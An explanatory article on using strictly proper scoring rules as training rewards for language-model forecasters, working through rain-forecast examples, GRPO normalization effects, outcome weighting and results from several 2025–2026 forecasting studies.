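# Strictly proper scoring rules as reward signals for forecasters that revise themselves

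## Strictly proper scoring rules and their use as training rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the eventual outcome and returns a number, which can be used to pay or rank forecasters. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the highest expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a rule of this kind in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good published another in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the name to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, describe a broad consensus across disciplines that scores for probability forecasts should at least be proper. This is a weaker condition, under which no report has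 a higher expected score than the honest one, though others may tie with it.

Developers of language models now use the same formulas as training rewards. The model forecasts an event, the forecast's score becomes the reward, and training adjusts the model to increase that reward. The mathematics of propriety still applies, but only under the same conditions. Outcomes can be few, arrive late, or go unrecorded, and some systems record the outcomes of their own forecasts. Any of these can make the report with the highest expected reward differ from the model's belief, and training then pushes the model toward that report. The size of this shift can often be calculated, and a single rain forecast is enough to set up the calculation.

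### Paying for a 30% chance of rain

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. Let p be her belief, r the probability she reports, and y the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her client cannot see p, so the client has to set her pay using only r and y.

Paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened, r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not, can reward her for misreporting her beliefs. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.3 and reports 0.3, she expects 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If she reports 0, she expects 0.70. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the same example with three kinds of weather, where a forecaster who thinks sun is 70% likely expects to earn more by announcing that sun is certain. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on this problem in a 1956 paper. In a letter to the economist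 Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first step was to motivate a weatherman to tell his client his actual subjective probabilities, which restricts the payoff rules the client can use.

Three payoff rules that meet the restriction appear throughout the research on trained forecasters:

- The Brier reward is −(r − y)², minus the squared gap between report and outcome. Many sources print it without the minus sign, so that lower is better.
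- The log reward is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln r if it rains, ln(1 − r) if it does not. It has no lower bound, so a forecaster who reports 0 and then gets wet loses an infinite amount.
- The spherical reward takes the probability given to what happened and divides it by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The numerator is the failed scheme from above, and the division repairs it.

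The table gives the average pay that a forecaster with a belief of 0.3 can expect from four different reports.

| Report r | Failed scheme | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | −0.300 | −∞ | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.660 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 0.3 | 0.580 | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.707 |

The columns have different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The honest report scores highest in each of the last three columns, but the three rewards treat errors on either side of it differently. The Brier reward penalizes reports of 0.1 and 0.5 equally. The log reward penalizes the low report nearly twice as much as the high one, and the spherical reward penalizes the high report more.

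For the Brier reward the proof is short. Her expected pay is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain r, so nothing she reports can change it. The term −(r − p)² is zero when r = p and negative everywhere else. The honest report is therefore the unique best one, and a misreport costs her exactly (r − p)² on average. (Neyman adds up squared errors over all outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question doubles every figure here and changes nothing else.)

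The penalty for misreporting is small when the report is close to the forecaster's belief. Shading a forecast by five percentage points incurs a penalty of 0.0025, compared with 0.04 for twenty points. Strict propriety guarantees that a single report is best, but not that the incentive to give it is strong, so a modest competing incentive can outweigh the penalty for a small deviation.

Neyman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, gives a geometric argument that also covers the other rules. If an honest forecaster's expected score is plotted against the probability she assigns to rain, a strictly proper rule produces a strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upward everywhere. The tangent to this curve at her report r gives her score if it rains (its height at 1) and her score if it does not (its height at 0). A forecaster who believes p but reports r therefore expects a score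 equal to the tangent's height at p. Because the curve is strictly convex, it lies above the tangent everywhere except at r, and the vertical gap at p is the expected score she loses by misreporting. Conversely, any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

### Hedging, honest uncertainty and calibration

Hedging means reporting something other than one's belief because doing so brings a higher reward. The forecaster under the failed scheme hedges by moving from 30% to zero, although in everyday speech the word suggests moving toward the middle. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point to a large experimental literature in which people misreport their expectations when they have a reason to, such as reducing risk or standing out from other forecasters.

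A cautious report is not in itself evidence of hedging. The term p(1 − p) in the Brier calculation is the expected loss that remains after an honest report, and it depends on how much the forecaster knows. A forecaster who believes 50% can expect a score no better than −0.25, while one who believes 5% can expect about −0.05. The first scores lower because she knows less, and misreporting her belief would lower her expected score further. A report of 50% can come from a forecaster who has no idea and says so, or from one who believes 30% but has learned that reporting 50% brings a higher reward. Telling them apart requires an independent estimate of p, which for a trained model usually means the frequency of similar events.

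Researchers often measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Foster and Hart (2021) use rain as an example in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. A single day's weather cannot refute a 70% forecast, but if it rains on far fewer than 70% of the days given that forecast, the forecaster is miscalibrated. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins (commonly ten), measures the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin.

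A forecaster can get a low ECE without any skill. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 965 questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved yes. Answering 28.5% every time would give an ECE of exactly zero. Even without knowing the outcomes, a forecaster could answer 27.0% every time, the rate in the training questions, and get an ECE of 0.015. The paper's starting model, before any forecasting training, had an ECE of 0.110, about seven times as high. But the model had a better Brier score than the constant answer (0.186 against 0.204, where lower is better), because it could at least partly tell likely events from unlikely ones.

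Meteorologists have long called the constant forecast climatology. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, their term for how close forecast probabilities are to 0 or 1. A strictly proper score penalizes this lack of sharpness whenever the forecaster knew more than she reported. If her beliefs vary from question to question and she reports their average every time, her expected Brier reward falls by the variance of those beliefs.

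Foster and Hart describe a more elaborate way to be calibrated without foresight. A forecaster can choose each day's forecast, partly at random, so that its error tends to offset accumulated past errors. This guarantees long-run calibration whatever the weather. They call this "forecast-hedging", using "hedging" in its financial sense rather than to mean misreporting a belief. They also concede that the method involves no prediction and suggest "backcasting" as a more accurate term. A calibration figure can therefore count as evidence of good forecasting only alongside a proper score.

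### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning methods train a model using a numerical reward for each attempt, without example answers to copy. The model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces its possible outputs. A policy gradient is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters would raise its average reward, and training takes many small steps in that direction.

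Turtel and colleagues used a typical procedure. The model receives a question, such as whether a politician will win a runoff, along with news from before a cutoff date. It writes out its reasoning and a probability eight times. A separate resolver, which never sees the forecasts, determines the outcome from later news. The training program scores each forecast, subtracts the group's average score, and changes the model's parameters so that forecasts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. This method is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Some versions of GRPO also rescale the score differences within a group, which can change which forecasts earn the most reward.

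A small example shows why this moves the model toward the correct probability, and why it does so only on average. In the example, it rains on 30% of a set of days with the same evidence, and the model samples the reports 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 under the Brier reward. The table shows how far each report's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Report | Dry day | Rainy day | Average over all days |
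|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 0.3 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |

A report of 0.3 scores best on average when 70% of days are dry and 30% are rainy, even though the lowest possible report scores best on each dry day and the highest on each rainy day. A dry day pushes the report r down with force 2r, and a rainy day pushes it up with force 2(1 − r). Weighted by how often each kind of day occurs, these pushes cancel at r = 0.3.

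In this account, p is a frequency in the data, whereas for the human forecaster it was a belief. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) states explicitly that, under a strictly proper rule, a fitted model reaches the best expected score if and only if its distribution matches the true one. Gneiting and Raftery give the large-sample version, in which the parameters with the best average score approach the true parameters as the number of observations grows without limit. Their result assumes that the model family includes the true distribution, and a training run on several thousand questions is some way from that limit.

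A forecasting agent that searches for its own evidence may miss an important article, and no scoring rule can make its report reflect an article it never found. *AlphaBet* (2026) distinguishes an information gap, between what the full archive would support and what the retrieved evidence supports, from a reporting gap, between what the retrieved evidence supports and what the agent states. Strict propriety bears on the reporting gap because it makes one report optimal given the retrieved evidence, but it does not ensure that the agent searches well.

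A scoring rule can shape a model's reports even if the model has no intention of being honest and no private opinion to conceal. Training makes reports that earn more reward more likely. The model therefore appears candid if the highest-reward report equals the frequency of the event, but learns to state the wrong number if it doesn't. "Hedging" in a trained model is thus best understood as a description of how its reports compare with the evidence, not of its character.

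The simplest reward gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model chooses between "rain" and "dry", its expected reward is the probability it places on the correct option. As with the failed payment scheme, the model does best by putting all its probability on "dry". *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that selects among listed options, makes this point and proposes a small fix, which is to subtract the probability the model gave its chosen answer from the reward. A confident wrong answer then earns less than a tentative one, and a right answer that the model thought unlikely earns more than one it was sure of.

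This correction to right-or-wrong marking works because, on average, it trains the model to reduce its Brier score, which is a strictly proper rule. If the model picks option k with probability p_k, and the target probability of that option is d_k, then the average reward for picking it is d_k − p_k. The average policy gradient is therefore the sum, over the options, of (d_k − p_k) times the gradient of p_k. This is the negative gradient of ½Σ(p_k − d_k)², which is half the Brier score. In three runs with different random seeds, the model trained this way had an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 under ordinary supervised training. ECE was lower in all three runs, though only slightly in the first.

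### Two ways for a forecaster to revise itself

A forecaster can revise itself in two ways. It can update its forecasts as news arrives while the system that produces them stays fixed, or it can change that system's parameters, notes or rules in response to its scores. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both kinds of forecaster. One, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, keeps a compressed record of its current probability and reasons, and updates that record as it gathers evidence. Another, ForecastCompass, stores the factors that proved predictive separately from lessons about its own calibration, and rewrites both after questions resolve. Its parameters never change, but its later forecasts depend on its earlier scores. Xu and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether such a memory adapts to a changing world better than fixed parameters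 do.

Strictly proper scoring rules can, in principle, still reward honesty when a forecaster updates on news. Sums of strictly proper scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster who reports every day and collects the total does best to report each day's belief on that day. Flaws in the scores matter more when a forecaster rewrites itself in response to them, because it carries those flaws into every later forecast, including forecasts that nobody will ever score. A human forecaster may stay honest despite a badly designed payment.

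### What the guarantee assumes

The proof above took several things for granted.

- The forecaster maximises the average of the score itself. Hoga and Lehmann set risk aversion aside in their analysis and note that it would be a further reason to misreport. For a trained model, the relevant quantity is whatever the training program computes from the score.
- The score counts equally under every outcome.
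- Someone records the outcome whatever it turns out to be.
- The forecaster influences neither the event nor the record of it.

McCarthy's 1956 paper assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and observes that most later work adopts it without saying so. The assumption is safe for rain, but much less safe for a published economic outlook, or for an AI agent that forecasts whether its own task will succeed and then logs the result itself.

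A client who pays a forecaster by her score can multiply every payment by the same positive constant, or add a bonus that depends only on the outcome, without changing her best report, as Taggart and Loveday set out for scoring functions in general. For example, an extra 10 on every rainy day doesn't affect her best report because she receives it whatever she reports. Multiplying the score by a factor that depends on the outcome, however, can change her best report.

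### Unequal outcome weights

Suppose the score counts w₁ times if the event happens and w₀ times if it does not. The forecaster then maximises

w₁p S(r, 1) + w₀(1 − p) S(r, 0),

where S(r, y) is any strictly proper score. Divide the whole expression by w₁p + w₀(1 − p). That quantity does not depend on r, so the division leaves the best report unchanged. The two coefficients now add up to 1, and the expression has become the expected score of a forecaster whose belief is

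r* = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

Under a strictly proper rule, this imaginary forecaster does best by reporting her belief, r*. The real forecaster therefore also does best by reporting r*, the tilted target, although her own belief is p. For the Brier reward, setting the derivative of −w₁p(1 − r)² − w₀(1 − p)r² with respect to r to zero gives the same formula.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, and the Brier reward gives twice as much weight to cases where the event happens, she maximizes her expected reward by reporting 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. Her expected reward is −0.323 for that report and −0.357 for the honest 30%. If a training run applied these weights throughout, events to which the model gave 46% would happen 30% of the time.

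The weights multiply the forecaster's odds by w₁/w₀. With weights of 2 to 1, a belief of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, becomes odds of 6 to 7. The distortion is zero at 0% and 100% and largest in the middle of the range. At 2 to 1, a belief of 5% becomes about 10%, 50% becomes 67% and 95% becomes 97%, and the shift never exceeds about 17 percentage points. For a given belief, the distortion depends only on the ratio of the weights and not on the scoring rule, so replacing the Brier reward with the log reward does not remove it.

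The general lemma comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1982 studied how a rational agent reports under a very wide class of scores, many of them not proper. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) restates his central tool, a transform that uses the slopes of the score under the two outcomes to recover the agent's probability from its report. For a smooth proper score, the transform returns the report itself, and for a weighted one it returns w₀r / (w₀r + w₁(1 − r)), which is the formula above solved for p. Hoga and Lehmann use Lindley's lemma to analyse forecasters who discount, meaning they value earlier payments more. When a question can resolve early only if the event happens, discounting puts extra weight on that outcome.

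Outcomes can be weighted unequally without anyone intending it. Suppose the resolver records every rainy day but only half of the dry ones, and a forecast with no recorded outcome earns zero reward. A dry day then counts on average for half as much as a rainy one, so a forecaster with a belief of 30% should again say 46%. If the resolver records only the rainy days, w₀ is zero and the best report is 100% for anyone who thinks rain is possible. Public attention can have a similar effect. Hoga and Lehmann cite work on the forecaster's dilemma, in which people look back at forecasts after a financial crash or a pandemic but seldom after a quiet year, so someone who always predicts calamity can end up with a better reputation than a skilled forecaster.

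A user who knows the tilt can reverse it. If the weights were 2 to 1, applying Lindley's transform to a report of 46% recovers 30%. The correction requires weights that stay the same across questions and a forecaster that has reached its target, which a model part-way through training may not have done. It also requires weights that the forecaster's report cannot change. If the report changes the chance of rain or what the resolver writes down, then p or the weights become functions of r, so the expression to maximise is no longer a weighted average with fixed coefficients and the formula for r* does not apply.

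## Few outcomes per question: five scoring rules compared on one model

A forecaster does best by reporting her belief under any strictly proper rule, so in principle a developer could use any of them. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice matters by training the same language model five times, each with a different rule as the reward. The resulting models differed, partly because the rules penalize the same error differently and partly by chance, since each training question has only one yes-or-no outcome, however many forecasts the model makes on it.

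The model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The training set held 7,076 questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, about 27% of which resolved yes, and the team kept another 965 for testing. The model made eight forecasts per question, and training compared their scores. Standard GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, but the team skipped this step because it would make the reward's scale vary from question to question. Each run lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so it could use about 51,000 forecasts but at most 6,400 outcomes, one per question.

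### Where each rule makes errors costly

Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical rules. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), belong to a family from Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, who showed that every proper rule is a weighted sum of simple decisions. Picture a client who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds some threshold c. An unneeded umbrella costs her c, and getting wet costs her 1 − c. If the forecaster believes p but reports a higher number r, the misreport changes the client's decision only when c lies between p and r, and it then costs her c − p on average. Adding up over clients with every possible threshold gives the expected penalty for the misreport:

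∫ (c − p) w(c) dc, taken from p to r.

Proper rules differ in their weight function w(c), which sets how much each threshold counts. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier penalty, (r − p)². The log rule has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit toward 0% and 100%. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) identifies w(c) with the rule's local curvature, which in the geometric picture is how sharply the curve of honest expected scores bends at each probability.

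The table shows each rule's weight at four probabilities, relative to its own weight at 50%.

| Reward | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 25 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 12 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Beta(8,8) | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.30 | 1 |

Beta(8,8) is still strictly proper, but a forecaster who believes 5% and reports 10% loses less than 1/2,000 as much as one who believes 50% and reports 55%. Most events in this dataset did not happen, so a good forecaster would give many of them low probabilities, where Beta(8,8) barely distinguishes good reports from poor ones.

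### What the five models learned

Turtel and colleagues sampled five forecasts from each trained model on each test question. The table also includes the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tokens are the average number of word fragments per answer.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE | AUC | Tokens |
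|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (starting model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant margin. Beta(8,8) improved it least and barely changed the calibration error, as its weights would suggest. The Brier scores for the other four were within 0.0032 of one another.

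In this comparison, the models trained on the log and Brier scores each did best on their own score, but the Beta(8,8) model had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five. The ranking also depended on how many forecasts the team sampled per question. With one forecast instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model came first on the Brier score, the log score and ECE.

The team then used a statistical model of forecasting error to split each model's improvement into bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the part that doesn't. The figures are percentages of the starting model's estimated Brier score, and a negative figure means the component got worse.

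| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

More than half of every model's gain came from reducing bias. Bias is probably the easiest error to correct from single outcomes, because every question provides evidence about it, and 6,400 outcomes are enough to estimate the overall frequency of yes to within about one percentage point. Learning which questions deserve higher forecasts is harder, and AUC rose by less than 0.03 in every run. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes can, in some setups, encourage a model to just predict base rates.

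The log and Brier models gained almost the same total, about 10%, but in different ways. This difference was the only contrast that held up when Turtel and colleagues trained each of the two three times with different random seeds. In the repeat, the log models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), even though the Brier models were trained on that score. Average AUC was identical at 0.7395. The log models still had the lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although one of their three runs scored 0.063, within the range of the Brier runs. The error split again showed more information in the Brier models and less noise and less bias in the log models, with a posterior probability above 99.9% for each difference. Three runs per rule are still few, so that probability is less reliable as a prediction for new runs than as a description of these.

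The Brier model's forecasts contain more information than the log model's but also more noise, which averaging reduces. In the original comparison, taking the median of five forecasts raised the Brier model's AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log model's from 0.741 to 0.752. A user may therefore prefer the Brier model when they can generate several forecasts per question and the log model when they act on only one.

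These differences may not all be due to the scoring rules. The spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) rewards had one training run each, and the three runs with the Brier reward differed by up to 0.0047 in Brier score, more than the spread among the four best rules. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much per answer as the spherical model, so the runs used different amounts of computing power. The team also used the same training parameters for all five rewards, though the rewards have different scales and might each have needed their own.

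Turtel and colleagues moved every probability below 0.001 or above 0.999 to the nearer limit before scoring it, which altered the log rule in particular. If a forecaster believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 0, her expected loss is then only about 0.014 higher than if she had reported 1%, instead of infinite. The clipped rule is still proper, though it gives all reports below 0.1% the same score. Capping the loss at the same level without clipping the forecast would have been worse, because anyone with a belief below about 0.27% would then minimize their expected loss by reporting zero.

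### How slowly single outcomes reveal a misreport

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the Brier reward, honestly reporting 70% instead of 60% earns her 0.07 more if the event happens and 0.13 less if it doesn't. The average advantage of honesty is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, which is (r − p)² as before. The standard deviation of the advantage is 0.092, about nine times its average.

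For any belief p and report r, the honest report's advantage on one question is

(r − p)(r + p − 2y),

with mean (r − p)² and standard deviation 2|r − p|√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n. For the mean to exceed two standard errors, so that the honest report comes out ahead about 98% of the time, the number of questions has to be at least

n = 16 p(1 − p) / (r − p)².

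Halving the misreport quadruples the number of questions. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the log reward.

| Belief | Report | Average Brier penalty | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 336 | 351 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 1,344 | 1,295 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 304 | 380 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 1,584 | 2,013 |

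Switching rules hardly changes the number of questions needed to detect a given misreport, because a rule's weight multiplies both the average advantage of the honest report and the scatter in that advantage. For very small misreports the weight cancels out entirely. The weight does affect how much an error counts relative to errors on other questions, and a model with one set of parameters has to trade these off. Reporting 60% for a belief of 70% loses 100 times as much expected reward as reporting 2% for a belief of 1% under the Brier rule, but only about 7 times as much under the log rule.

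The calculation also shows roughly how small a misreport the test set could detect. With 965 questions and a belief of 28.5%, the smallest misreport that passes the two-standard-error test is about six percentage points, which worsens the Brier score by 0.0034. The four best rules differed by slightly less than that.

The reasoning so far treats the n questions as alike. Several hundred are enough if a model is ten points too low on everything, because every question then counts as evidence. But if it is ten points too low only on central bank decisions, the evidence has to come from those questions and similar ones. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats noise and sparsity as separate difficulties for this reason. The outcome of a US presidential election, for example, is hard to predict from early evidence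 (noise), and there is only one election every four years (sparsity).

### Rare events

For an event with a 1% chance, honestly reporting 1% is the unique best choice under the Brier reward, but reporting 2% lowers the expected reward by only 0.0001. Suppose a training set contains 500 such questions, about five of which should resolve yes. Reporting 2% on all of them scores better than reporting 1% if eight or more resolve yes, which happens about one time in eight. Reporting zero also beats 1% if two or fewer do, which is about as likely. Training on that set could thus push the model toward double the right probability or toward ruling the event out, even with a proper reward and no fault in the data.

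The log reward gives rare events a larger share of the training signal, but it also makes each surprise more disruptive. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the log reward is −4.6, compared with −0.69 after a forecast of 50%. The forecasting company Mantic also trained GPT-OSS-120B, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It found the Brier reward more stable than the log reward and suggested that this may be because the Brier reward is bounded. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Turtel and colleagues' clipping also limits the effect of such surprises, which may be why their log runs went smoothly.

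### How noise affects training

Researchers can directly measure how much noisy outcomes impair training only if they know the true probabilities, which real events never reveal. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) therefore used school-level arithmetic word problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage chance. He rewarded one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model based on the squared distance between its response and the answer. For another copy, he replaced the answer in the reward with a random outcome, which was 100 with that percentage chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first copy gave the right number about 75% of the time. The second averaged about 65% over several runs, slightly below the 67.5% of a copy rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

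Levy also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of real questions, and they ended up answering 50% to everything, which is the best constant answer only if half the events happen. In a note added in October 2026, he wrote that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation had weakened these results, so they probably overstate the harm done by noise alone. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log reward without that division to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. So training on a few thousand questions with one outcome each can improve a model's forecasts considerably, at least when it starts out badly calibrated.

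Forecasts in other runs drifted toward 0% or 100%. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with the Brier reward and standard GRPO. Of its forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the chance at almost zero, and its forecast was 0.000. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%, but some answers lapsed into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Penalties for such text, along with 100,000 extra machine-generated questions, reduced both problems. The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, reached a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained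 model and 0.151 for market prices. A high share of extreme forecasts is not necessarily an error, since many events really are unlikely, but forecasts of exactly zero are harder to justify.

Repeating questions can cause the same drift, even with a proper reward. Once a model has trained on a question and learned to recognise it, the frequency of yes for that question is 0 or 1, so reporting that same 0 or 1 maximises the reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found severe overfitting when they reused questions, so they showed the model each question only once. Lee and colleagues similarly warn against long training and suggest stopping early. Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that rewarding a single realised outcome teaches a model to write reasoning that explains the result instead of reasoning that the evidence supported at the time.

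A developer who cannot reuse questions can either find more of them or make each one less noisy. Mantic did both for a later system, an agent that answers numerical questions with a full probability distribution. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that about 848,000 numerical questions resolved on three large platforms in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained once duplicates and off-topic or low-quality questions were removed. Mantic therefore generated 45,000 more from the news. The post also illustrates the noise with a simulation in which an overconfident forecast beat the calibrated one in 60% of 250 draws, although the calibrated forecast did much better on average.

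To reduce that noise, Mantic mixed the log score on the actual outcome with the average log score the forecast would earn if a reference forecast, produced by a group of stronger models, were correct. Suppose the outcome has weight λ and the reference has weight 1 − λ. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who believes the probability is p, when the reference probability is q, maximizes its expected reward by reporting λp + (1 − λ)q. With equal weights, a belief of 30% and a reference of 40%, that report is 35%.

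The reference introduces that bias but also reduces the number of outcomes the model needs. Only the outcome part of the reward is random, so the number of questions needed to tell the highest-reward report from a nearby one is multiplied by about λ². With equal weights, the earlier example needs 84 questions instead of 336. Using the reference helps while it is more accurate than the model and outcomes are scarce. As outcomes accumulate, the noise averages out but the reference's errors do not, and a model that has become more accurate than the reference gets a lower expected reward for reporting its own forecast than for moving it toward the reference.

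## Scores compared within a group: GRPO training and prize contests

Mantic's reference forecast changes which report earns the highest reward by changing the score itself. A training algorithm can also do this after scoring, even with a strictly proper reward and many outcomes. Standard GRPO does it by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation. Forecasting contests that give a prize only to the top scorer distort reports in much the same way.

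### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The model makes a group of G forecasts on the same question, mostly 4, 8 or 16 in the studies discussed here. The training program scores each forecast and subtracts the group's average score. Standard GRPO then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. The sign and size of the result determine whether training makes that forecast more or less likely, and by how much.

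In the earlier example, rain falls on 30% of days and the model reports 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 under the Brier reward. That example left out the division by the standard deviation of the four scores, which is 0.183 on a dry day and 0.271 on a rainy one. The table includes this division.

| Report | Average after subtracting the mean | Average after also dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
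| 0.3 | +0.06 | +0.37 |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.72 |

Before the division, reports of 0.1 and 0.5 tie, as they should, because they are equally far from the correct report of 0.3. Afterwards, 0.1 is nearly as good as the correct report and 0.5 earns almost nothing. Scores vary less on dry days, so the division enlarges them more and the model learns more from those days.

### Subtracting the mean

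Subtracting the group mean shortens the average update without changing its direction. Let Rᵢ be the score of forecast i, and let ψᵢ be the gradient of the log of its probability, which is the direction in which changing the parameters makes that forecast more likely. With raw scores, the average update is g = E[ψᵢRᵢ]. Subtracting the mean subtracts E[ψᵢRⱼ]/G from g for each of the G forecasts j in the group, including i itself.

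For any other forecast j, this term is zero. The two forecasts are independent once the outcome is fixed, and ψᵢ averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible forecasts must add up to 1. For forecast i itself, the term is g/G. The average update is therefore

g − g/G = (1 − 1/G) g.

With eight forecasts, the update points in the same direction but is 7/8 as long, and the training signal is much less noisy. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), avoids the shortening by comparing each forecast's score with the average score of the others.

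The proof requires that each score depend only on its own forecast and the outcome. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that break this condition, such as a bonus for differing from the group's other answers. With such rewards, subtracting the group's mean favours answers that lower the other answers' scores. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The group's average reward was highest when the model's answers matched the real distribution of opinion, so it worked like a Brier reward for a forecast spread over many samples. Training using GRPO with two answers per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model came to give the majority answer almost every time. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole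 group's reward lowered the error to 0.08 instead. Forecasting runs that score each forecast separately, as most do, don't have this problem.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

All the forecasts in a group share one outcome, so the divisor can differ between outcomes. Call the standard deviation of the scores σ₁ if the event happens and σ₀ if it does not. On average, the division then multiplies the score by 1/σ₁ in the first case and 1/σ₀ in the second. These are outcome weights, and they give the tilted target

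r* = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derived these weights for yes-or-no questions, as an approximation for large groups. In the rain example, the weights move the target from 30% to about 22%.

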